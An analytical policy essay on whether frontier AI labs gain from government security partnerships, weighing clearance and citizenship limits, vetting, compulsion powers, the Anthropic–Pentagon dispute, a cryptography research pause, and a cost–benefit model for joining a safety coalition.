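When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining. All 11 were immigrants educated in other countries, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). They were star recruits hired at one moment, so they don't represent all of Meta's researchers. Meta also received approvals for around 6,300 skilled-worker visas in 2025, according to The Star's version of the same article (2025). Holders of these visas are not citizens, but the total covers every kind of job at Meta.

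A survey by the think tank MacroPolo, cited by Just Security, found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Many of them work outside the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed Chinese AI researchers at American institutions and found that 87 of them, the vast majority, were still at such institutions six years later. Forty-one worked at companies and 40 were professors.

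Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in July 2023 that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This much-quoted figure predates much of the labs' recent hiring.

Birthplace is a poor guide to eligibility, because immigrants who become citizens can hold clearances. IFP's *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) found that 25 of 42 leading American AI companies had at least one immigrant founder. Its examples include Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI who was born in South Africa and has been a US citizen since 2002. A lab's share of non-citizens is therefore lower than its share of immigrants, perhaps much lower among people who have been in the country for decades. The non-citizen share is probably highest among recent graduates, who do much of the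 hands-on research.

Google DeepMind is based in London, so many of its researchers are presumably not American. They could work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre instead of an American agency. British vetting generally depends more on how long someone has lived in the country than on citizenship, although some posts are open only to British nationals.

### When the engineers cannot hear the warning

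Suppose 40 engineers look after the servers that hold a lab's model weights, and 24 of them are US citizens. The lab's head of security, who has a clearance, learns in a secure room that a foreign service can break into one of the programs the team uses. The full report explains how, but she may share it only with people who have both a clearance and a need to know.

If the fix needs five engineers, and which five depends only on who happened to write the affected code, the chance that all five are citizens is

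24/40 × 23/39 × 22/38 × 21/37 × 20/36 ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 per cent. On average three of the five would be eligible. If two engineers are enough, the chance rises to 35 per cent.

Eligible people still need a clearance, and most won't have one. If the lab had already cleared six of the 24, the chance that five people picked at random were all cleared would be about 1 in 110,000. The lab also couldn't clear the others in time after the warning came, since the average Top Secret case takes eight months.

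A lab could pick citizens to look after its most sensitive systems and have them cleared in advance, but it would then be assigning that work by citizenship rather than skill. It might also have to take people off projects they know well.

The head of security could tell the team to switch off the program by Friday and give no reason. That works when the fix is a single step, but engineers who must rewrite code can't test a repair against an attack that nobody will describe to them. They may also delay a disruptive job if they don't know its purpose. And a thoughtful engineer can infer a good deal about what is in the report from a sudden order to remove one obscure program, so the agency may not allow the head of security to give that order.

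### Effects on hiring, colleagues and publication

Mitch and colleagues warn that requiring clearances for sensitive AI jobs could restrict access to foreign-born researchers and slow the development of advanced systems. Clearing five people on a security team would hardly affect recruitment, but if the agency expected a clearance from everyone who could access the model weights, the lab would lose a large share of its candidates for some of its most important research jobs.

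Researchers excluded by such a rule have other options. Chinese companies and universities now do research at or near the frontier, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, so Chinese researchers no longer have to move abroad to do it. A lab's attitude to researchers' home country can also affect where they work. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, wrote in 2025 that he had left Anthropic for Google partly because of how Anthropic's executives publicly described China, according to the copy of Metz and Tan's article that Low (2025) posted. That is one person's account, and it concerns what executives said, not clearances.

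Clearances are also harder for some citizens to get than others. Adjudicators consider foreign influence, so an engineer born in Ohio with no relatives abroad will usually have a simpler case than a naturalised colleague whose parents live in Shanghai. The colleague may wait longer or be refused, and the lab may then have to explain to a trusted employee why she can't join a meeting.

Labs have already experienced this division without any security partnership. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June. According to Just Security, administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs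 from frontier models generally, but they left the idea out of the June executive order because of industry objections.

Export law also separates staff by nationality. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California counts as an export to the employee's country. The company may need a licence for each person, and exceptions for partner countries don't cover Chinese nationals. A lab that declined the agency's help would still have to follow these rules, so a partnership adds only the exclusions that come with classified work.

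The effect on open research is harder to measure. A cleared engineer who wants to publish a better way to protect model weights may have to wait for a government review, and so may any co-authors. Some researchers will avoid this by refusing a clearance, which leaves the briefings to managers who publish little. That limits the harm to science, but the people who hear the secrets may be poorly placed to use them. Clearance rules could also restrict research more directly. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering requiring clearances for sensitive AI cryptography work.

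### Tearlines and unclassified advice

The obvious solution to the problem of the 40 engineers is to tell them less. An agency can do this with a tearline, named for the line on a printed report where a recipient could tear off the part that could be shared more widely. In the example, the classified part might explain that the agency had listened to two foreign officers discussing the break-in. Below the line, the report would name the program and the versions at risk, and list the traces an intruder leaves. The whole team could read that part, whatever their citizenship.

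However, removing the source also removes the evidence, so the engineers cannot judge whether the warning rests on a recording or a rumour. Sometimes the useful detail is itself the secret. If only three people in a foreign intelligence service know about a method, the service would learn from published traces of it that someone had betrayed them or was listening. The agency would have to choose between protecting the lab and protecting its source, and the lab would have no say.

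Often there's no such conflict, because much useful advice was never secret or no longer needs to be. In 2023 American agencies published a warning about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that had broken into American infrastructure, and included details to help defenders look for it. CISA keeps a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. A lab that hasn't fixed those flaws in its own systems would gain more from fixing them than from a classified briefing.

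The broad assessments that executives want may well be classified, but only a handful of executives would need clearance. Engineers mostly need technical facts, which an agency can more easily strip of their sources. On this view, a lab could get most of the benefit with perhaps half a dozen cleared people.

This reply is strong for a lab at the lower security levels but weaker at Level 5. Advice that a lab could get only from an intelligence agency is the most likely to stay secret, so citizenship rules do the most harm where the help is most valuable. Faster clearances, which Anthropic asked for in 2025, would shorten the wait but not make more people eligible.

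### Checks without a clearance

A lab can have a new engineer checked for links to a foreign intelligence service without showing the engineer any secrets. Mitch and colleagues suggest that DCSA could run parts of its background investigation, such as the search for those links, and pass its findings to the lab. The lab would then decide whom to hire and what access to give them.

Such a check could cover foreign nationals, but DCSA would need new legal authority and new procedures before it could start. The president's June 2026 memorandum can't provide that authority, because the White House required agencies to carry it out within existing law. A foreign engineer who passed the check would be trusted with the weights but still couldn't read a classified warning about attempts to steal them.

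Under a simpler scheme, the lab would send names to a federal agency, which would search security databases and answer only pass or fail. The government has done this for other industries. Port workers need a credential that requires identity, criminal and terrorism checks. Chemical plants once had to screen staff against the terrorist watchlist, and the programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access.

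A watchlist of suspected terrorists is probably a poor model for catching spies, though. A foreign intelligence service would prefer to recruit someone with a clean record, and may approach an employee years after the check. Mitch and colleagues add that these databases contain little information about staff who are careless or short of money.

They also warn of false positives, which are a serious problem when very few employees are spies. Imagine a lab with 2,000 staff, two of whom work for a foreign service. Suppose a check catches one of the two and wrongly flags one in every 200 innocent people. It would flag about 11 people, ten of them innocent. If the government told the lab only that each had failed, the lab could not tell which one was the spy, and the ten innocent people might lose their access or their jobs without knowing why.

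Vetting raises privacy and employment questions even where nobody needs a clearance. Labs and agencies would have to agree on who keeps the personal data, for how long, and what counts against someone. California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application. Another California law lets people request a copy of an investigative report an outside firm compiles about them for an employer. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this right can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies should not show candidates their counterintelligence assessments.

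Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. That would ease the legal difficulty but make a wrong recommendation harder to challenge.

One proposal is to match each person's check to the harm they could do. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of official lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would answer questions about regular travel, business interests and continuing contacts abroad. The few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, followed by continuous monitoring. Defence exporters already use a similar test, which looks at contacts and conduct as well as nationality. Labs could do much of this themselves, using government files to supplement their checks on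 the last group. The system would also help foreign staff, because a lab with credible checks could better answer officials who wanted to exclude them all.

### Labs that already have cleared staff

Much of the burden of clearances falls on a lab only once. Google and Microsoft handled classified government data before they trained frontier models, and they have secure rooms, cleared staff and managers who know the rules. In 2025 Mitch and colleagues thought newer labs might lack these. The gap has since narrowed. OpenAI relies on its own cleared engineers under its agreement with the Pentagon, and Anthropic reportedly has engineers working inside the NSA.

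A lab that cleared staff to serve government customers would have done so whether or not it accepted security help, but they may be the wrong people to work with the agencies on security. An engineer who installs models for the military doesn't necessarily know how the company guards its weights, and would still need a reason to see reports about threats to those weights.

A lab that needs more cleared staff can hire people who already have clearances. According to the Performance Accountability Council, DCSA takes only about two days to approve a transfer for someone the government has already vetted, at least within the Defense Department. These people are expensive because contractors already compete hard for them. They could attend briefings and write instructions for the rest of the team, but someone recruited from a defence contractor would take months to learn the lab's systems well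 enough to know what to ask.

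## How voluntary cooperation can turn into compulsion

A lab can stop attending classified briefings if it finds them more trouble than they are worth. It is much harder to refuse compulsion, which can be a legal order or a request backed by a credible penalty, such as the loss of a contract. Ropes & Gray saw a risk of compulsion in the testing scheme of June 2026, but the US government can also compel labs that have never accepted its help.

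### Powers the government already has

| Power | What the government can demand | Who decides | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Communications of foreigners abroad, and help in collecting them | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence, under procedures a secret court approves each year | Directives are secret |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for defence orders, and information about a company's business | The president, who delegates to departments such as Defense and Commerce | Usually open, though a contract may be classified |
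| Export controls | A licence before foreigners, including staff in the US, may use a model | The Commerce Department | Rules are public, but letters to single companies need not be |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Removal of a company's products from government systems | The defence secretary or another agency head | The reasons can stay secret |
| Invention secrecy order | Silence about an invention in a patent application | The patent office, at a defence agency's request | The invention stays secret |

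Section 702 is the power most likely to affect a lab's customers. A directive can require a company to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance" that the government needs to collect a foreign target's communications. A lab would have to provide the target's chatbot conversations but not model weights, which are not communications. The government pays the company's costs and shields it from lawsuits, and the company can ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to set a directive aside.

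In 2022 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled for a company, reportedly a data-centre operator, that had challenged a Section 702 directive. The court found that the company fell outside the law's definition of a communications provider, and an appeals court agreed the next year. In April 2024 Congress widened the definition to cover almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. A lab that stores its users' conversations would struggle to argue that it falls outside the new definition. The 2024 act extended Section 702 only to April 2026, but even a lapse would not stop collection at once, because directives already in force last until the court's annual approval runs out.

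The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject such an order if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale. A lab could argue that its limits on military use are among those terms. No court seems to have ruled on that, or on whether the Act could make a lab retrain a model. The Act also lets the government demand information. In October 2023, President Biden used it to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but another president could restore the requirement just as easily.

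Export controls can work faster. The Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that a product now needs a licence, without publishing a rule first. Congress has exempted these decisions from most of the usual ways of challenging an agency in court. The department could therefore use one letter to cut off every foreign customer and foreign employee from a model.

Two laws let officials keep risky suppliers out of government systems. A 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers similar risks from "any person". Both apply only to government purchasing, so they pose little risk to a lab that sells nothing to the government or its contractors.

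Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office issues a secrecy order if a defence agency thinks that publishing a patent application would harm national security. The order bars the inventor from disclosing the invention for a year at a time. Around 6,000 of these orders are in force. In 1978 the NSA obtained one against George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who had applied to patent an encryption device, but the government withdrew it within months after he protested publicly. A lab can avoid these orders by not applying for a patent.

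The June 2026 order rules out a general licensing requirement for releasing models, and none of the five powers amounts to one. But the government could combine the powers to much the same effect.

### Yahoo's case in the secret court

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that Section 702 later replaced. It let the government order communications companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Yahoo received directives that year and refused to comply, arguing that they violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The government took the company to the surveillance court, where Yahoo's lawyers could not see all the material the judge saw.

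The judge ruled against Yahoo in April 2008. While the company appealed, the government asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day and to double the fine every week. After n weeks Yahoo would have owed

total = 7 × $250,000 × (2ⁿ − 1),

which is about $26 million after four weeks and $446 million after eight. After 12 weeks the total would have been about $7.2 billion, roughly Yahoo's entire revenue for 2008. The company began to comply in May. In August a higher secret court upheld the order, ruling that surveillance of this kind did not need a warrant.

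The court published a censored version of its decision in January 2009 that did not name Yahoo. The public did not learn that Yahoo had fought the case until 2013, after the Snowden leaks, and the court released most of the papers the following year. So Yahoo paid to resist but could not tell its customers, who might have thought better of the company for it.

Yahoo received its orders because foreigners used its email service, not because it had asked the NSA for help. A lab with millions of foreign users is in the same position, even if it carefully avoids the agency.

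### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Before 2026 Anthropic had unusually close ties with the government. The Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop every limit on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

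On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

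Anthropic refused. On the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here". More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and the company estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

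Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government had relied on both supply-chain laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and that the 2010 law did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems.

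The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who can "manipulate" a product so that it won't perform some function, whatever their motive. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and would not allow certain uses, so the majority thought the department could exclude it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a way of forcing contract terms on suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

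The government's case has some merit. An army cannot plan around software if its maker might withhold part of it, and the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that this creates an operational risk even when the maker does not intend sabotage. But the department could have avoided that risk by buying from another company, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

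The courts also disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin attributed its action to Anthropic's public criticism, and the D.C. Circuit attributed it to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. The D.C. Circuit's explanation should worry other labs more, because a lab can avoid criticizing the Pentagon publicly but cannot refuse a contract term without the Pentagon knowing.

As of late November the designation under the 2018 law still stood, while Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's business with other agencies. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing because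 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic also faced export controls when a June order cut foreign nationals off from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 18 days. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 as a result. The agency had been using an earlier Mythos model since the spring, despite the Pentagon's ban. Lin cited the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about Mythos as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage.

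### The pause in cryptography research

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies confirmed this in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, and said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

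Much of the rest comes from unnamed sources. According to VandeHei's Axios article of 6 December (reposted on LessWrong by interstice, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI in the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause. Officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

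According to Constantin (2026), in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports*, The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from code-breaking mathematics. The New York Times then attributed pauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic to a request from the NSA, and Reuters added Google on 6 December. The Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post, said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, dates the order to stop to only days before the NSA's public warning about encryption on 2 December, which conflicts with Anthropic pausing in October at the agency's request.

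The joint statement does not mention a pause or a request for one. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used encryption. These measures are consistent with a pause but do not confirm one. VandeHei was not sure that every lab had agreed.

Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering more lasting rules. The agency might require clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit how far commercial users can use AI to look for weaknesses, and require labs to show it any significant code-breaking result first. It has shown the proposals to the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the government means to make them binding, or who would enforce them.

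A right to the first look would worsen the conflict between the NSA's two missions, spying on foreign communications and protecting American ones. The agency could learn how to read a foreign government's messages while everyone else kept using the faulty encryption. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that you never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the NSA. He also doubted that the rules would work, because foreign researchers can do the same mathematics. Other experts said a clearance requirement could stop foreign staff from continuing their own research.

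On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman defended the government's role in deciding who sees such results and when, calling encryption "a little bit of special case" because the state has such a strong interest in it. Two days earlier, Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, had argued in Fortune against slowing legitimate research because adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. OpenAI had endorsed her argument in the joint statement. The two positions are compatible if the government controls disclosure but lets the research continue, though pausing the research is hard to reconcile with Goldwasser's argument.

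It is unclear whether the pause counts as compulsion. No report mentions a penalty for refusing, and Altman's remarks suggest that at least one lab's chief executive thought the government was entitled to ask. A Reuters source cited by Wheatley said Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated. By October the company had lost an appeal over the Pentagon's designation and had spent part of June under an export order, so it may have understood the possible consequences of refusing without being threatened.

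VandeHei's report about unreleased models is more serious, if correct. He writes that the NSA examines them more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret system of regulation, although he approves of it. The public evidence is a few sentences in a single article, and he does not name the models or their developers, or explain what would happen to a lab that released one anyway. If the labs had submitted the models voluntarily and then felt bound by the result, the system would be close to the mandatory approval that the June order forbids.

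### What a partnership adds to the risk

The NSA had not been protecting Yahoo, and Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon was over a product it was selling. Neither company would have escaped by turning down security help. A lab weighing up an offer should therefore count only the increase in its risk. Let p₀ be the chance that the government compels a lab that has refused help, and p₁ the chance for the same lab if it accepts. If H is the harm that compulsion would do,

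added cost = (p₁ − p₀) × H.

Suppose, for illustration, that compulsion would cost the lab $2 billion (H) and that the partnership raises the chance of it from 10 to 13 per cent. The lab's expected loss from compulsion rises from $200 million to $260 million, so only $60 million of it is a cost of accepting help. Nobody can measure these probabilities, but it is possible to ask how a partnership might change them.

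An agency that knows more about a lab has a better idea of what to demand. This matters little for a Section 702 directive, which needs only an identifier such as a foreign target's email address. It matters much more for export controls or a request to stop a line of research, because officials must first know that the model or the research exists. The cryptography case is the best evidence for this, since the request to pause came after the labs had told the government about their progress. However, the labs reported their findings because the weaknesses put everyone at risk, and a lab without a security partnership might well have done the same. Publishing the results instead would also have alerted the government, but later.

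An agency red team that gets into a lab's network could come across research that the lab has not yet decided to report. Putting research files off limits would remove most of this risk but would make the test less thorough.

A lasting technical connection could also make an order easier to carry out. After the attacks of September 2001, several American telephone companies gave the NSA calls and records at the president's request, without court orders. After The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, one company preferred that a court compel it to hand over its records, according to a 2009 draft report by the NSA's inspector general that Snowden later leaked. The surveillance court began issuing such orders in May 2006, when the collection was already running, so nobody had to build it. Voluntary cooperation had become a legal duty, partly because a company wanted the protection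 of an order.

Most security help needs no such connection. A threat briefing leaves nothing behind in the lab's systems, and a red team's accounts can be deleted when the test ends. The closest parallel would be an agency continuously monitoring a lab's network for intruders, because the monitoring equipment might also carry customers' conversations. Labs have more reason to refuse this kind of help than any other. Alternatively, they could run the equipment themselves and send the agency only the alerts.

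A lab could also come to depend on the agency. If its engineers designed their defences around warnings that only the NSA can provide, the agency could threaten to withhold them. The threat would not be very credible, because the government does not want a foreign service to steal the lab's weights either. Dependence on government sales is a more familiar problem. Joseph Nacchio, who ran the telephone company Qwest, claimed that it lost government contracts after he turned down an NSA request in early 2001. He made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges. A jury convicted him of insider trading, and nobody has established that his claim about the contracts was true.

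The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic with a supply-chain designation only because the company's products were in military systems, and Anthropic still refused to give in. Supply-chain laws would give the government very little leverage over a lab that accepted only security help and sold it nothing. But accepting security help may lead to government sales, because staff with clearances and good contacts at the agency make those sales easier.

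Each request a lab accepts may also make the next one harder to refuse. The proposed cryptography rules seem to fit this pattern, because the NSA drew them up after three labs had reportedly agreed to pause. But voluntary cooperation does not always become compulsory. After the dispute over Davida's patent, the NSA wanted to see cryptographers' papers before publication. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended that authors submit papers voluntarily, and some did for years, but Congress never required it. Academics could ignore the NSA more safely than labs can, though, because labs need export permission and often government customers.

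A precedent set by one lab affects its rivals too. If OpenAI's acceptance of a rule makes the government more likely to impose it on everyone, the risk also rises for a lab that refuses all help, so that lab gains nothing by staying out. The D.C. Circuit's ruling similarly affects other labs. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. That danger depends on whether a lab sells to the Pentagon, not on whether the NSA has tested its network.

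On this evidence, ordinary security help probably raises the risk of compulsion slightly, mostly because officials learn sooner and in more detail what a lab has. The risk would rise much more for a lab that gave an agency a permanent connection to its systems.

### Whether close ties can protect a lab

Close ties could instead lower the risk of compulsion. Officials who know a lab's staff may call them before issuing an order, and an agency that relies on a lab's models has a reason to defend it. For example, the NSA made exceptions for Anthropic's models during the Pentagon dispute. In April, seven weeks after Trump ordered every agency to drop the company, Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials, in talks that Lin's order describes as "productive and constructive." The labs in the cryptography case also had a say in what the government disclosed, and they saw the NSA's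 proposed rules before the public did.

But such friends have limited power. An intelligence agency may help a lab resist the agency's own demands, but it may be little help against those of the Commerce Department or the White House. Anthropic's clearance and contract did not stop the Pentagon from designating it a supply-chain risk, and the NSA's interest in Mythos 5 did not stop the export order, which left parts of the agency without the model.

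Anthropic's good record helped it before Judge Lin, who relied on two years of clearances and praise from officials to conclude that the Pentagon's security concerns were a pretext. A lab that had kept its distance from the government would not have had this evidence. The D.C. Circuit was not persuaded, though, so the protection depends on which court hears the case and which law the government uses.

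A lab gives up much of its legal protection when it quietly agrees to an informal request. Yahoo could take its objections to a judge because it had a formal directive to challenge. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in a case brought by the National Rifle Association that officials may not threaten a company's business partners to suppress speech. Lin cited that decision in Anthropic's favour, and a lab might use it against pressure not to publish research. The lab would first need to refuse, and to have a record of what officials asked for and threatened.

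A lab could insist that the agency put every request in writing and name any legal power behind it. It could also keep its security contacts separate from its government sales team, and reserve the right to end the partnership without losing existing contracts. The most useful term would be a promise that the agency will not use what it learns while protecting the lab to justify an order against the lab. The promise would not bind other agencies, so they could still use the information unless the first agency also agreed not to share it.

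## How much of the inducement is left after these costs

A holdout will join a safety coalition for the security help alone only if

V − C > R,

where V is the yearly value of the help, R is the cost of the coalition's rules and C is the total of the four added costs: visibility (what the agency learns about the lab), reputation, staffing and compulsion. V depends on how much the help reduces the risk of a serious theft, such as the theft of the best model's weights:

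V = (yearly chance of theft without the help − chance with it) × the lab's own loss.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab would lose $10 billion if a foreign service stole its best model, and the chance of that in any year is 4 per cent. Agency help cuts the chance to 3 per cent, so V is 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million a year. The coalition's rules cost the lab $50 million a year. If nothing else mattered, the lab would join and gain $50 million a year.

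But the added costs come to $80 million. That leaves only $20 million of benefit to cover the $50 million cost of the rules, so the lab stays out. If safeguards halve the added costs, $60 million of benefit remains and the lab joins.

If a private security firm could provide $60 million of the same protection at a negligible price, the state's help would be worth only the other $40 million, half of what it costs the lab to accept it. The lab would then turn the help down even if the coalition had no rules. With the safeguards in place, the benefit would equal the added costs, leaving nothing to offset the cost of the rules.

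| $ million a year | V | C | V − C | R | The lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring added costs | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 | joins |
| With added costs | 100 | 80 | 20 | 50 | stays out |
| Safeguards halve the added costs | 100 | 40 | 60 | 50 | joins |
| Private firm available, no safeguards | 40 | 80 | −40 | 50 | stays out and refuses the help |
| Private firm available, with safeguards | 40 | 40 | 0 | 50 | stays out |

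With the full added costs, the lab would join only if the help cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 1.3 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. The lab could not tell afterwards whether the help had worked, because a 3 per cent chance means a theft every 33 years on average and a 4 per cent chance means one every 25. Its managers would notice a lost contract or a delayed clearance, though, so they may well give C more weight than V.

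### What changes the figures

A recent theft, at the lab or at a rival, would make managers think the risk was higher. If the lab in the example came to believe the yearly chance of theft was 8 per cent, and the help still prevented a quarter of thefts, V would double to $200 million and the lab would join even without safeguards. Google, for example, contacted the NSA in 2010 after hackers had broken in. The alarm would probably fade within a year or two, so a coalition would need to have its offer ready before the theft.

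Foreign customers increase C because they have the most reason to fear an American spy agency. The losses after the Snowden leaks were modest overall but hit firms without a European base hardest. A lab that sells mainly to American businesses has less to lose.

A lab that has already paid for cleared staff has a lower C, but it may also need the coalition's help less because it already gets some of that help elsewhere. According to Mitch and colleagues, companies such as Microsoft and Google already take part in classified intelligence-sharing. If half the benefit in the example already reached the lab this way, joining the coalition would add only $50 million, which would not exceed the cost of the rules even if C were zero.

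Some costs of government attention don't count towards C, because a lab bears them whether or not it works with the agency. Breaking Defense (2026) reported a complaint from Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, that under the June 2026 order a developer can decline the testing programme but "can't decline the label" of a covered frontier model. If the label puts off customers, a lab that avoids the agency loses them too. The more of these costs the government imposes on every lab, the less a lab saves by keeping its distance.

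The closest thing to a safety coalition so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

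Auditors' fees are probably a small part of R. Delay could cost far more. If a new model would bring in $1.2 billion a year, a rule that delayed it by a month would cost $100 million in sales, twice the R in the example. The size of the loss depends largely on whether rivals wait too. If they all do, customers have no better model to switch to, and most of the sales are only postponed.

Once a lab's rivals have all joined the coalition, the rules would no longer put it behind them if it joined too, and staff and customers are less likely to single it out for working with an agency. But it would also lose the lead it has while its rivals wait for audits. The last holdout has the most to gain from staying out if the rules really slow members down. If the rules are light, the lead is worth little and joining is easy, but the coalition achieves less.

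### Harm that falls on other people

V includes only the lab's own losses. A thief copies the weights, so the lab still has its model and mostly loses business to whoever sells access to the copy. If a foreign service kept the model for its own hackers, the lab might lose very few sales while hospitals and power companies suffered the attacks.

Other industries have had the same problem. Mitch and colleagues give the example of American chemical plants. More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of one, and Congress did not leave the plants to decide how much security those people needed.

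Suppose that the theft in the example would also do $40 billion of harm to other people. Cutting the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point would be worth $400 million a year to them, but the lab would still decline the partnership because its own costs would exceed its benefits by $30 million a year. A government could make up the shortfall with slightly more than $30 million a year in money or cheap computing power, and the public would gain far more than that. Security help therefore works better as an inducement when combined with other benefits.

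Unfortunately, the same figures make it hard to threaten a holdout. A government that withheld help would expose the public to an extra $400 million a year of expected harm in order to pressure one company. A holdout that understood this would expect to get the help anyway. Withholding it makes sense only if the coalition's rules would prevent more harm than the theft would cause.

The government could avoid this dilemma by warning every lab about planned attacks and reserving other benefits for members, such as earlier red-team tests. This offer would be more credible but less valuable, because labs would get the most useful help without joining.

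### What a lab can get elsewhere

VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency able to red-team the top models, but this claim doesn't compare it with private firms. Mitch and colleagues note that Google and Microsoft have their own security red teams, and that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to hire outside testers occasionally.

In the example, the state's free help would be the better deal only if the private firm charged more than $40 million a year, not counting the coalition's rules. But a private firm can't offer the state's secret files or intercepted calls, which matter most against the best attackers. A lab that can't yet stop ordinary criminals could buy most of what it needs from private firms, so the state's help would add more once the lab had basic security in place.

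Labs can also help each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, announced in March 2025 that its member firms had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Mitch and colleagues think exchanges among companies may suit firms that are reluctant to tell the government about break-ins.

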